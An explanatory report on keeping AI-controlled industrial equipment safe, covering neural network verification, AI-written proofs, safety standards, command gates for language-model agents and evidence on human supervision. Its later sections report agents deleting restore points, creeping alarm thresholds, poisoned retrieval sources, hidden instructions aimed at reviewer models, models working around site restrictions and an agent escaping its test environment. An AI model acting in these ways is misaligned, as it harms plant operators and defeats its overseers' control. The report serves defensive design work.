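Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each of y's two terms is between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, but this bound is too loose. They split the problem into two cases. If x is positive, the second term is zero, so y is at most 1. If x is negative or zero, the first term is zero, so y is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.5.

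With 300 units, each either active or at zero, there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoided trying them all. It used the simplex algorithm, a method for solving sets of linear inequalities that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. It ignored the ReLU rule at first, then corrected units that violated it, and split the problem into cases only when a unit kept violating the rule. Katz and colleagues proved the property about the approaching intruder for all 42 networks they checked. For some other properties, the search found counterexamples or ran out of time.

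These proofs cover a single piece of advice at one moment. To prove that two aircraft never collide, engineers would also have to model how both fly as the advice changes from second to second. The proof would then depend on the sensors and the model of the aircraft, just as the tank's proof depends on its gauge and valve.

### What verification tools can do in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks at the annual competition for neural network verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams entered, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported the year before in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

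Each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit. It earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time, but loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The time limits for one benchmark can total at most six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes each for 100 questions. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, came first among the 13 tools in the 2026 ranking. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, was second, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List and Université Paris-Saclay, was third.

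The winner works much like the toy example, but on a far larger scale. It calculates bounds for each layer on a graphics processor, tightens them, and splits the problem into cases if the bounds are still too loose. It can also handle transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The benchmarks include image classifiers much larger than ACAS Xu, such as VGG16, with about 138 million weights.

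However, the properties that tools check for image classifiers tend to be much narrower. A tool typically checks whether any change below a fixed size to one picture could alter the network's answer, so proofs for 100 pictures cover only a small neighbourhood around each of them. The properties checked for ACAS Xu can be broader because "an intruder straight ahead" can be written as ranges for five numbers, while nobody can write "every picture that contains a child" as ranges of pixel values.

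Zheng and colleagues see severe difficulties with scale and specification in verifying large general-purpose models directly. Faster computers would therefore solve only part of the problem. Ladner and colleagues write that neural network verification "remains an open problem", despite years of work.

Operators of the tank might want to know that a higher level never leads to a higher pump speed. This property relates two runs of the same network, and the competition's original specification language couldn't express such properties. The language's developers released a new version in 2026 to fix this and other limitations.

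Rounding also complicates verification. Many methods assume exact arithmetic, but chips round their results, so one tool may prove a property while another finds an input that breaks it by a tiny amount on a real computer. For 2026, the organisers decided that a counterexample refutes a proof only if it breaks the property with no tolerance when run on one fixed version of the software. If the output misses by up to 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't count rival proofs as wrong. Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline cases could come out differently on other software. A plant operator would need a proof that either accounts for rounding or leaves a margin larger than the rounding error.

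Verification is most promising for small networks that work from a few physical measurements. A network that sets a pump's speed from several sensor readings could be about the size of ACAS Xu, and engineers might prove that it always commands zero speed when the gauge reads above 9.5 metres. Such a proof could reduce demands on the guard, but it wouldn't replace the guard. It relies on the gauge being accurate, and engineers have to repeat it whenever they retrain the network.

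### When AI writes the proofs

Conventional software is easier to specify than a neural network, but proofs about it have taken a lot of work. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the verification company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

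The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The team turned these tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude had to prove that the program finishes normally for every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A fuzz test tries only some of those inputs. The proofs also assume that the processor and operating system behave as the team modeled them.

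*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of the proofs in its title. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 per instruction, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

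Nobody has to read every line of a proof, because a small program called a proof checker examines each step and rejects any proof that contains an error. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model sometimes writes nonsense, because the checker makes the model try again.

Proofs that require less work change little for the tank's guard, because engineers could already check its one-rule program completely. They matter more for the surrounding software, such as the operating system and the communication code. They could also make it practical to verify a guard that predicts an aircraft's path, or the full fallback controller that a system without a safe state needs. Engineers could repeat the proof after every update instead of avoiding updates. All of this supports the claim that a guard is perfect, and the figure for that claim is the hardest to justify in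 the reliability argument.

Choosing the specification is as hard as before. People can easily agree that a program shouldn't crash, and that requirement suits almost any program. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression method, follows its published standard, but people had to write that standard first. No published standard gives the right closing mark for a particular tank. If an engineer types 96.3 metres instead of 9.63, an AI model can still prove that the guard never crashes and follows its specification, but the guard will never close the valve.

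An AI model could draft the specification too. Zheng and colleagues would allow this only if engineers trace the draft to the system's requirements, compare it with the system's observed behaviour, and check that its conditions can all be true together. Suppose one part of the draft assumes that the gauge's error is below 0.05 metres and another assumes that it is above 0.1 metres. These assumptions can't both be true, so any conclusion follows from them, and a proof checker would accept a proof that the tank never overflows. Software can find this contradiction, but only someone who knows the plant can notice a missing hazard.

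Theorem is also trying to reduce specification work. Its *lf-lean* describes a system in which people write a generator once, and the generator then produces the specification for each new task. The company used the system to translate proofs from one formal language to another and reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification. A depot with 20 tanks could likewise use one template, filled in with each tank's height, filling rate and valve time, but a mistake in the template would affect all 20 guards. Similarly, if one AI model writes a guard's code, specification and proof, it can put the same misunderstanding into both the code and the specification, and the proof will show only that the two agree.

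### Industrial standards for AI and safety

Standards bodies are still deciding what evidence to ask for. Only one of the three documents that matter most for the proposal was finished by early December 2026.

| Document | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, for industry in general | Published in January 2024 | Describes possible evidence but requires none |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its successor | In preparation, in three parts | Will set requirements for methods, processes and architectures |
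| ED-324 / ARP6983, for aviation | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Records of data quality, training and model performance, and checks on the installed version |

The ISO/IEC report covers three uses of AI:

1. AI inside a safety function, such as a learned model that decides when to shut the tank's inlet valve.
2. Conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, which is the arrangement in the proposal.
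3. AI that helps engineers design and develop safety functions, such as a model that writes the guard's code.

The report's measures for controlling risk include a guard, which it calls a supervision function, that keeps a system within safe limits. For the AI component, the report discusses checks on the training data, the choice of accuracy measures, virtual and physical tests, and monitoring in service. It also rates AI technology by how well existing methods can deal with it. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under current safety standards. The report warns against components that keep learning in service.

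The successor will have the authority the report lacks. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside the existing safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 will give examples. BSI, the British standards body, says AI and functional-safety specialists are writing the series together. The new scope extends the third use to AI that helps "design, develop and verify" safety functions. The added word "verify" seems to cover proofs like Claude's, so engineers may eventually have agreed rules for using them.

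### The aviation draft

Aviation has gone further in specifying the evidence required. Current rules for aircraft software require developers to trace code to written requirements and show that their tests have exercised it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why this doesn't work for neural networks. The learned weights don't correspond to individual requirements. Every input also exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, and full coverage shows almost nothing about how thoroughly the network was tested.

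The new standard, a joint project of the European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International, therefore adds a separate process for the learned component:

1. Developers write down what the component must do.
2. They collect data, document its quality, and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They train the model and verify it against the requirements.
4. They show that the version installed on the aircraft performs like the one they trained.

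According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first edition covers only models that learned from labelled examples before installation and no longer change. Developers can't use it above assurance level C. Aviation reserves levels A and B for software whose failure could have the most serious consequences. The first edition would also exclude a component trained by trial and error, like the one at ENEOS, though the committee plans to cover that technique later.

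The committee has been slow to agree. Its first ballot at SAE closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft and now gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

The two main regulators also have reservations about the draft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks it focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The agency expects developers to measure how closely the model matches the expected outputs, how large its errors are likely to be, and how confident they can be in those figures. They must also describe the model's behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Neural-network verification could help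 most with sensitivity, because the competition's tools already check properties of that kind.

EASA, the European regulator, wants developers to quantify how much worse a model might perform on data it hasn't seen. It also asks for explanations that engineers and pilots can use, and it will initially reject learned components at levels A and B. It is still planning for greater autonomy, however. EASA (2026) published draft guidance that includes reinforcement learning and operations with no person present, and took comments until 12 August.

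In the United States, a small neural network developed by Collins Aerospace has already gone through part of this process. It recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and the company chose level D because a pilot always decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on how such evidence could meet the existing rules. The project shows that regulators can accept a neural network for a task where errors have minor consequences, but it provides little evidence about one that flies the aircraft.

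A guard might let developers use AI in more critical functions, just as a level A monitor can already let them use a conventional level C channel in such functions. The new draft leaves the safety assessment of the whole system largely unchanged. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA won't lower the level of a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system. Developers would have to show that the guard prevents the harm when the AI component fails. They could show this much more easily for a limit on altitude or speed than for a camera that has to recognise a runway.

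## Fixed checks on the commands of language-model agents

The AI component at the tank chooses one number, the pump speed. An AI agent built on a language model can do much more, because it carries out a task by calling a series of software tools. Within a minute it might read an alarm log, change a set point, restart a server and close a maintenance ticket. Its guard has to check commands, which are harder to judge than a pump speed.

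### Commands that are valid but wrong

A pump usually moves a tank towards an unsafe state gradually, so a guard can measure the remaining margin. Many commands, such as deleting a file, have no such margin. They are either carried out or not, so a barrier-function filter has no intermediate value to select.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a database's disk use below 80%. The agent finds that the backup volume is 95% full and contains a folder called "active". It takes the name to mean backups still in progress and deletes the contents to free up space, but the folder holds the database's only active restore points. The command is correctly written, matches the permitted patterns and comes from an agent with permission to run it. He and Yu call this a semantic failure, because the mistake is in what the command means in that situation.

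Errors can also build up over a sequence of reasonable steps. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) imagines an agent at a computing centre that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could loosen a tolerance, add numerical damping or drop the diagnostic that reveals the fault. Any of these might make the simulation finish, but would also hide evidence that something is wrong with the physics. An agent told to reduce nuisance alarms at the depot could similarly raise the tank's alarm level five centimetres at a time.

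An attacker may also cause the mistake. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, describes an assistant that looks things up for electricity grid operators in manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. An operator short of time may accept it because it seems to follow procedure.

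### How a command gate works

A command gate is fixed code that stands between the agent and the equipment. Like the guard in a Simplex design, it is separate from the learned component. The agent has no passwords for the equipment and no direct connection to it, so it can only send requests to the gate. A full gate would work like this:

1. The agent proposes an action in a fixed format that names the equipment, the operation, the new value and the conditions that must still hold afterwards.
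2. The gate checks the agent's identity. The agent should have its own, because CISA and ASD’s ACSC want logs to distinguish an AI from people and ordinary machines.
3. It checks that this agent may perform this operation on this equipment.
4. It checks that the new value is within the allowed range.
5. It checks the state of the plant, such as whether the gauge works and whether an alarm is active.
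6. It checks the rate, counting the agent's recent changes as well as the new one.
7. It stages the action, which means holding it briefly while software simulates the effect or a person looks at it.
8. It checks the plant's state again, executes the action, and logs the request, the checks and the result.
9. If one of the conditions from step 1 no longer holds, it restores the old value where that is possible.

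The second state check is needed because an approval can go out of date while an action waits. He and Yu use a counter that goes up whenever the system changes. Each approval includes the count at the time it is issued, and the gate rejects the approval if the count has since changed. With a single counter for a whole site, every change would cancel all other pending approvals, so they use separate counters for parts that don't affect each other.

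How strict the gate should be depends on the action. DeBardeleben argues that the evidence needed to trust an agent should grow with what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. He and Yu turn this idea into a score, R, between 0 and 1:

R_base = max(B × P, γ × I, λ × D)

R = 1 − (1 − R_base) × (1 − η × U)

B is the share of the system affected, P the level of privilege the action needs, I how irreversible it is, D how sensitive the data are, and U how incomplete or outdated the evidence is. The operator chooses the weights γ, λ and η. Suppose that deleting the backups scores 0.1 for B, 0.5 for P, 1 for I and 0.3 for D, and that γ and λ are both 0.8. R_base is then the largest of 0.05, 0.8 and 0.24, which is 0.8. If U and η are both 0.5, the uncertain evidence raises R to 0.85. The formula uses the largest term because averaging in the low scores would understate the risk of a deletion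 that nobody can undo.

For the tank, a gate could approve a small set-point change automatically but require a person's approval to drain the tank. Thapa and colleagues call this kind of arrangement bounded deployment, which combines narrow permissions, controlled access to tools, isolation, ways to reverse a change, and human approval for some actions.

### A set-point change during maintenance

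Suppose the tank's level and set point are both 6 metres. A large delivery is due the next day, so the agent proposes raising the set point to 7 metres to start preparing for it.

| Check | Rule | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent must be registered | It is | Pass |
| Permission | The agent may change this set point | It asks to change this one | Pass |
| Allowed values | 2 to 9 metres | 7 metres | Pass |
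| Plant state | Gauge working, no active alarm | Both true | Pass |
| Rate | At most 1 metre in ten minutes | 1 metre | Pass |

The gate approves the change. The ordinary controller detects that the level is a metre too low and starts the pump, which a fitter has opened for maintenance. The tank's high-level guard can't prevent this, because the petrol is more than three metres below the level that triggers the guard.

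Engineers can prevent this accident by connecting the gate to the maintenance records and adding a rule that nobody may change the set point while the pump is out of service. The gate can then catch the semantic error with an ordinary check. But the rule works only if the record is right, and a fitter may start work before anyone updates it. Plants also lock off the power to a machine during such work, which keeps the motor off even if the agent, the gate or the records are wrong.

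The new rule covers one situation, but the next error may involve a borrowed hose or a contractor's note that exists only on paper. Any specification can miss a hazard, and the problem is worse for agents because they can do so many different things.

### Pre-trade controls and Knight Capital

Stock trading has used automatic checks for years, because orders move too fast for people to approve each one. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the rule took effect in 2011 and requires brokers with direct market access to maintain controls on the financial and regulatory risks of that access. Their systems must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes or duplicates.

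The first firm penalised under the rule was Knight Capital, a large broker whose trading software had no learned component. The SEC (2013) traced the failure to 2005, when Knight moved a section of code in its order router and broke a function it had stopped using but not removed. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August some orders triggered the old function. The router could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

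In the first 45 minutes of trading, the router sent over 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. According to the SEC's order, quoted by Courthouse News, Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

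A check on single orders could have passed almost all of Knight's orders, because an order to buy a few hundred shares is unremarkable and the error was in the total. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control on orders just before they reached the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The router sent about 1,500 orders a second on average. If a gate had allowed 100 market orders for each of the 212 customer orders, or 21,200 in all, the router would have reached the limit in about 14 seconds. Knight had financial limits, but it hadn't connected them to the account where the shares were accumulating.

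Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, so they are weak evidence of how people respond to real alarms. Designers of command gates can learn more from how Knight reviewed its own controls. It mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, when it should also have considered what a faulty router could do.

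Knight is evidence of what a missing gate can cost, but much weaker evidence that gates work, since the rule had already been in force for about a year. The precedent is also limited because refusing a command at a plant can be dangerous, whereas a broker may lose some money when an order is refused. If an agent opens a tank's inlet valve by mistake and then tries to close it, a gate that allows one valve movement every ten minutes would reject the correction. Commands that move equipment towards its safe state therefore need different rules from other commands. Where no safe state exists, the designers have to decide what the gate does when it rejects a command.

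### What the security agencies advise

The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is more cautious than the trading rule. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can present invented information as fact. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT without a person in the loop, and warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

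Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies want operators to set thresholds in advance, so that the plant stops using the AI when its output falls below a required standard. Operators should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and include its failures in their safety and incident procedures.

A command gate fits the advice on safety decisions, because the language model only proposes an action and fixed code decides whether to allow it. If the gate also replaces the person, it doesn't meet the advice on active control. When an AI is updating control logic, however, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to determine when a person steps in, so a person need not approve everything. The guidance is general and presents no tests of how well any of these arrangements work.

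The agencies also prefer sending data out of the OT network to giving an AI a permanent connection into it. An agent that only analyses plant data can work this way, but one that changes set points needs a route into the network. A gate can limit that route to a few structured requests but can't remove it.

### Language models as reviewers

Semantic Quorum Assurance, a design by He and Yu, uses a panel of language models to catch the semantic errors that fixed rules miss. The panel reviews each proposal before it reaches the gate. The design is meant for cloud computing, where agents change databases, access rights and firewalls.

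The agent submits its proposal with a record of what it read and did. The system calculates the consequence score R and chooses two, four or seven reviewers, with more for riskier actions. They come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist. They can read selected data but can't change anything. Each reviewer votes, and the system gives the vote a confidence, c, based partly on that reviewer's past accuracy. The proposal passes if the approving votes, multiplied by each reviewer's weight, w, reach a threshold that rises with R:

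Σ w_i × c_i ≥ τ(R)

If three reviewers, each with a weight of 1, approve with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the total is 2.4, and a threshold of 2.5 would block the proposal. A confident rejection from a reviewer in a critical role blocks it regardless of the total. The gate is fixed code that verifies the signed votes and recomputes which reviewers should have been on the panel. It is the only component that can carry out the change.

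He and Yu tested the design on invented but realistic changes. The main results cover 250 safe and 120 unsafe cases, each run five times.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model checks its own work | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel wrongly approved about two of 600 unsafe trials. The panel of identical models did no better than a single model checking itself, so most of the benefit came from mixing different models. That result agrees with the older experiments on software versions that fail together. When He and Yu simulated reviewers whose errors all coincided, the share of unsafe changes approved rose to 8.4%.

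The comparison puts fixed rules at a disadvantage. The policy rules had access to the request and some labels attached to it, but not to the agent's evidence. He and Yu decided which cases were unsafe by applying fixed tests to the full state of the system, then checked those decisions by hand. A gate with the same tests and data should have caught nearly all of the unsafe cases. Part of the gap between 34.7% and 0.3% therefore comes from what the rules were not given. In a real plant nobody has written a test for every hazard. A panel might help with the hazards that have no test, but this experiment can't show how well it would do.

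He and Yu report other limits. They generated the cases from templates, excluded ambiguous ones from the main results, and didn't test safety-critical physical systems. An attacker can mislead a reviewer by hiding instructions in the material it reads, and a reviewer's accuracy may change when its developer updates the model. Median review times ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, which is fine for a set-point change but too slow to stop a runaway pump. He and Yu also want people to keep an emergency override for when the panel can't reach a decision.

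The panel of reviewers would conflict with the agencies' guidance if its approval alone could allow a dangerous action. He and Yu keep fixed policies as the first line of defence, so a plant could use the panel only to block or escalate actions that the fixed checks have already allowed. A mistaken approval would then do no more harm than having no panel, and a mistaken rejection would usually cause a delay. The main danger would be that engineers rely on the panel and write fewer fixed rules.

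### Validated physics as the final check

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) oppose letting language models judge safety at all. GURU is a system of cooperating agents that the US company MSBAI built for engineering and operations work. Language models translate a person's request into structured records with types and units, and can help people review evidence. Smaller learned models propose and rank actions. A rules engine checks each important action against hard limits, and an established physics program makes the final decision.

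The hard limits are vetoes, so a high score on one measure can't make up for breaking a limit on another. Depending on how serious a violation is, the engine can block the action, lower its ranking, switch to a fallback or call a person. In the planned version for a small nuclear reactor, the system would simulate about 100 variations of a proposed control movement before sending any command. If the results broke a limit on temperature or reactivity, a conventional protective system would take over.

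The strongest results come from aircraft design, where the agents set up airflow simulations. An earlier version produced a usable, converged solution in 0.75% of cases. A new way of generating the simulation grid raised this to 39%, even with randomly chosen settings, and learned selection of the settings raised it to 74% in a run of 100 cases. This shows that the learned models are useful, but it is weak evidence on whether the checks prevent harm, since a failed simulation only wastes computing time. In an older, more relevant test, the developers turned off the symbolic rules, and the grids' coverage of the thin air layer around the aircraft fell from 98% to 85%.

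Grosvenor and colleagues list which parts of GURU exist and which don't. The physics gate for the reactor is a research target, and not every agent has the check for unfamiliar inputs yet. In simulations with teams of aircraft, keeping the aircraft apart is one of the controller's goals but not yet a verified limit. GURU is therefore a detailed design for a plant gate, and its measured results come from tasks where mistakes do little harm.

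A physics simulation of the tank would also miss the fitter at the pump. It models petrol and not maintenance work, so it would show the level rising safely from 6 to 7 metres. A reviewer from He and Yu's panel might detect an entry in the work log, but it couldn't reliably calculate a reactor's temperature. The two designs address different errors, and neither replaces a lock on the pump's power supply.

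### Where the limits have to be enforced

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's models sometimes worked around restrictions on real websites. A plant therefore can't count an instruction in the agent's prompt as a limit, or a block on one tool if another tool leads to the same equipment. The limit has to be in something the agent can't change or bypass, such as its access rights, the network or the gate. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

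Limits built into an agent's environment can also fail. DeBardeleben reports that in July 2026, an agent in an OpenAI evaluation escaped its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into another company's production systems. DeBardeleben recommends separating the roles so that the process proposing an action is never its only approver and auditor. At the tank, the gate would run on its own computer, under an account the agent can't use, and send its logs somewhere the agent can't edit them. The high-level switch would stay wired directly to the inlet valve, with no network connection.

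## The case for taking people out of moment-to-moment decisions

A command gate can replace the person who approves each action. The case for doing so depends on how good a safeguard that person was. Supporters of ending such approvals make four claims: some dangers develop faster than anyone can act, people are poor supervisors of machines that rarely fail, waiting for a person can itself cause harm, and automatic protection has already outperformed people at certain tasks. All four are largely true, but they are much stronger arguments for automatic guards than for autonomous AI.

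### Dangers that develop faster than people can act

A short circuit on a transmission line can damage equipment and destabilise a grid in a fraction of a second. A protective relay detects the fault and signals a circuit breaker to open. The reference article *Electric Power, System Protection, Control, and Monitoring of* classes a relay as high-speed if it operates within 50 milliseconds, which is three cycles of a 60-hertz supply. Some relays are now much faster. T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech* describes a fault on a US line with a relay at each end. One relay operated in 1.56 milliseconds and the other in 2.21, and the fault was cleared after about 24 milliseconds. The breakers' mechanical movement took up nearly all of that time.

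A person needs about 250 milliseconds to press a button when an expected light comes on, ten times as long as the breakers took. Reacting to something unexpected takes longer. Marc Green estimated in a 2000 review of driver studies that drivers take about 1.5 seconds to start braking when something unexpectedly enters the road. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers need 2.7 seconds on average to take back control from an automated car.

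Those times are for a simple response to a clear signal, but operators in a plant first have to work out what is happening. Thapa and colleagues want infrastructure operators to measure the time from the start of a fault to its containment, including the time people spend checking, interpreting and passing on the alert and getting a decision approved.

Nuclear engineers allow for this delay when they design a reactor. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors published by ONR, the British nuclear regulator, expects automatic systems to handle any fast-acting fault without human help for about 30 minutes. ONR counts from when the control room receives an indication that protection is needed, while European regulators count from the initiating event. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for actions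 elsewhere on the site.

Suppose an alarm sounds at 12:00. Operators would probably understand the fault by 12:10, and starting a cooling system by hand takes them 15 minutes. In the safety case, designers still can't assume that the operators will begin before 12:30, so they have to plan for cooling to start at 12:45. If the reactor needs cooling by 12:40, the designers must make it start automatically. If a realistic diagnosis would take 50 minutes, they have to assume that the operators will begin at 12:50.

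The rule still lets operators start a protective system early and step in if it fails to work. But they should not be able to switch off or weaken a system that is responding correctly while the signal that triggered it persists. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident, and operators cut back the flow a few minutes later because they misread the water level. A design that followed the British guidance would have made it much harder for them to cut back the flow.

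The 30 minutes is a cautious design rule, and ONR acknowledges that it does not come from measurements of how long operators need. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when there are many alarms and the situation is unclear. ONR accepts exceptions for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver who is already controlling a load and only has to stop can be credited with reacting much sooner.

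The American evidence is also thinner than the rule's reputation suggests. In 1982, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated how much automating more operator actions would reduce risk. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, they assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 under the stress of the first minutes and once in 1,000 later. Even so, automating half of the early actions and a fifth of the later ones reduced the estimated total risk by less than 3%, partly because operators carried out only 10% of the early actions. The staff called their uncertainties very large. They closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, citing better training and emergency procedures.

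An industry standard set time limits for operator actions, but in 1995 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety opposed relying on it because its technical basis was not available for review. In an earlier simulator study for the NRC, 24 groups of operators went through ten exercises and generally responded within the times allowed by a draft of such a standard. This suggests that competent operators can often act in time, and the rule protects against the occasions when they don't.

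Speed alone is a weak reason for giving an AI component authority. Fixed logic has made the fastest decisions in power grids and reactors for decades, while the AI at ENEOS adjusts its tower about every 15 minutes and Google's cooling system chose settings every five. People could approve many decisions at that pace, although it would be tedious. In other cases the AI creates the time pressure by acting faster than anyone can follow, and the operator can slow it down with a rate limit. Automatic decisions also become less certain as they get faster, as the reference article on relays describes, and the relay that disconnected a healthy line in Ohio in 2003 shows the harm a wrong decision can do.

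### How well people supervise reliable machines

Even if there is enough time to act, a person still has to notice that something is wrong. After radar operators in the Second World War missed submarines that were visible on their screens, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial one step a second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. In results published in 1948, they missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. Psychologists call this drop in attention the vigilance decrement.

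People are worse at catching a machine's failures when the machine is consistently reliable. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The participants also had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82% when it kept changing. They had no trouble seeing the faults when monitoring was their only task, so they missed them because of how they divided their attention.

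Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, can make people miss problems the machine doesn't flag and follow its incorrect recommendations. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured both errors with 80 students in a flight simulation, half of whom had an automatic aid. The aid did not flag six events that the gauges showed clearly, and students with the aid responded to 59% of them, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

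In the best-known demonstration, published in 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot when they left, although half had just seen it lose its way. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* overstates the result by saying that everyone followed a robot that had malfunctioned, and that it led them towards a blocked exit. In the main experiment, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building that could have been a way out. It directed people to a dark, obstructed room only in a small follow-up test, where most participants still did not leave by the door they had come in through. Some participants may also have suspected that the emergency was staged.

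Newer experiments have found the same bias in professionals. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with the help of a language model. All of them had taken a course in using AI, but those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct advice.

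The broadest evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, who combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task apparently also know better when to overrule the AI.

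This suggests that adding a person to an AI that outperforms them can lower its accuracy. Htin describes an extreme case in which a hospital may buy a diagnostic AI because it detects patterns in images that no doctor can see, and then ask a doctor to verify its findings by looking at the images.

However, a poor supervisor may be much better than none. Skitka's students noticed 59% of the events that their aid missed. If a plant's AI component makes 1,000 dangerous errors and a supervisor catches 59% of them, 410 get through. Without a supervisor or a guard, all 1,000 do. So the experiments justify removing people only where a guard catches the same kinds of errors as they did, and more of them. For example, a guard that stops every overfill doesn't replace an operator who sometimes remembers that a fitter is working on the pump.

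Vaccaro's result is also hard to apply, because an operator would have to know that the AI is better than people at the task. For rare, dangerous situations, there are usually no figures on how well either performs. Htin wants to redesign the supervisor's job rather than abolish it, for example by having a judge write down the reasons for a sentence before seeing the computer's risk score.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

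Stopping to ask a person is usually the cautious choice for one driverless car at one junction. It may not be when many cars do it at once, as several hundred did in one city on the evening of 20 December 2025.

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that they may go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed.

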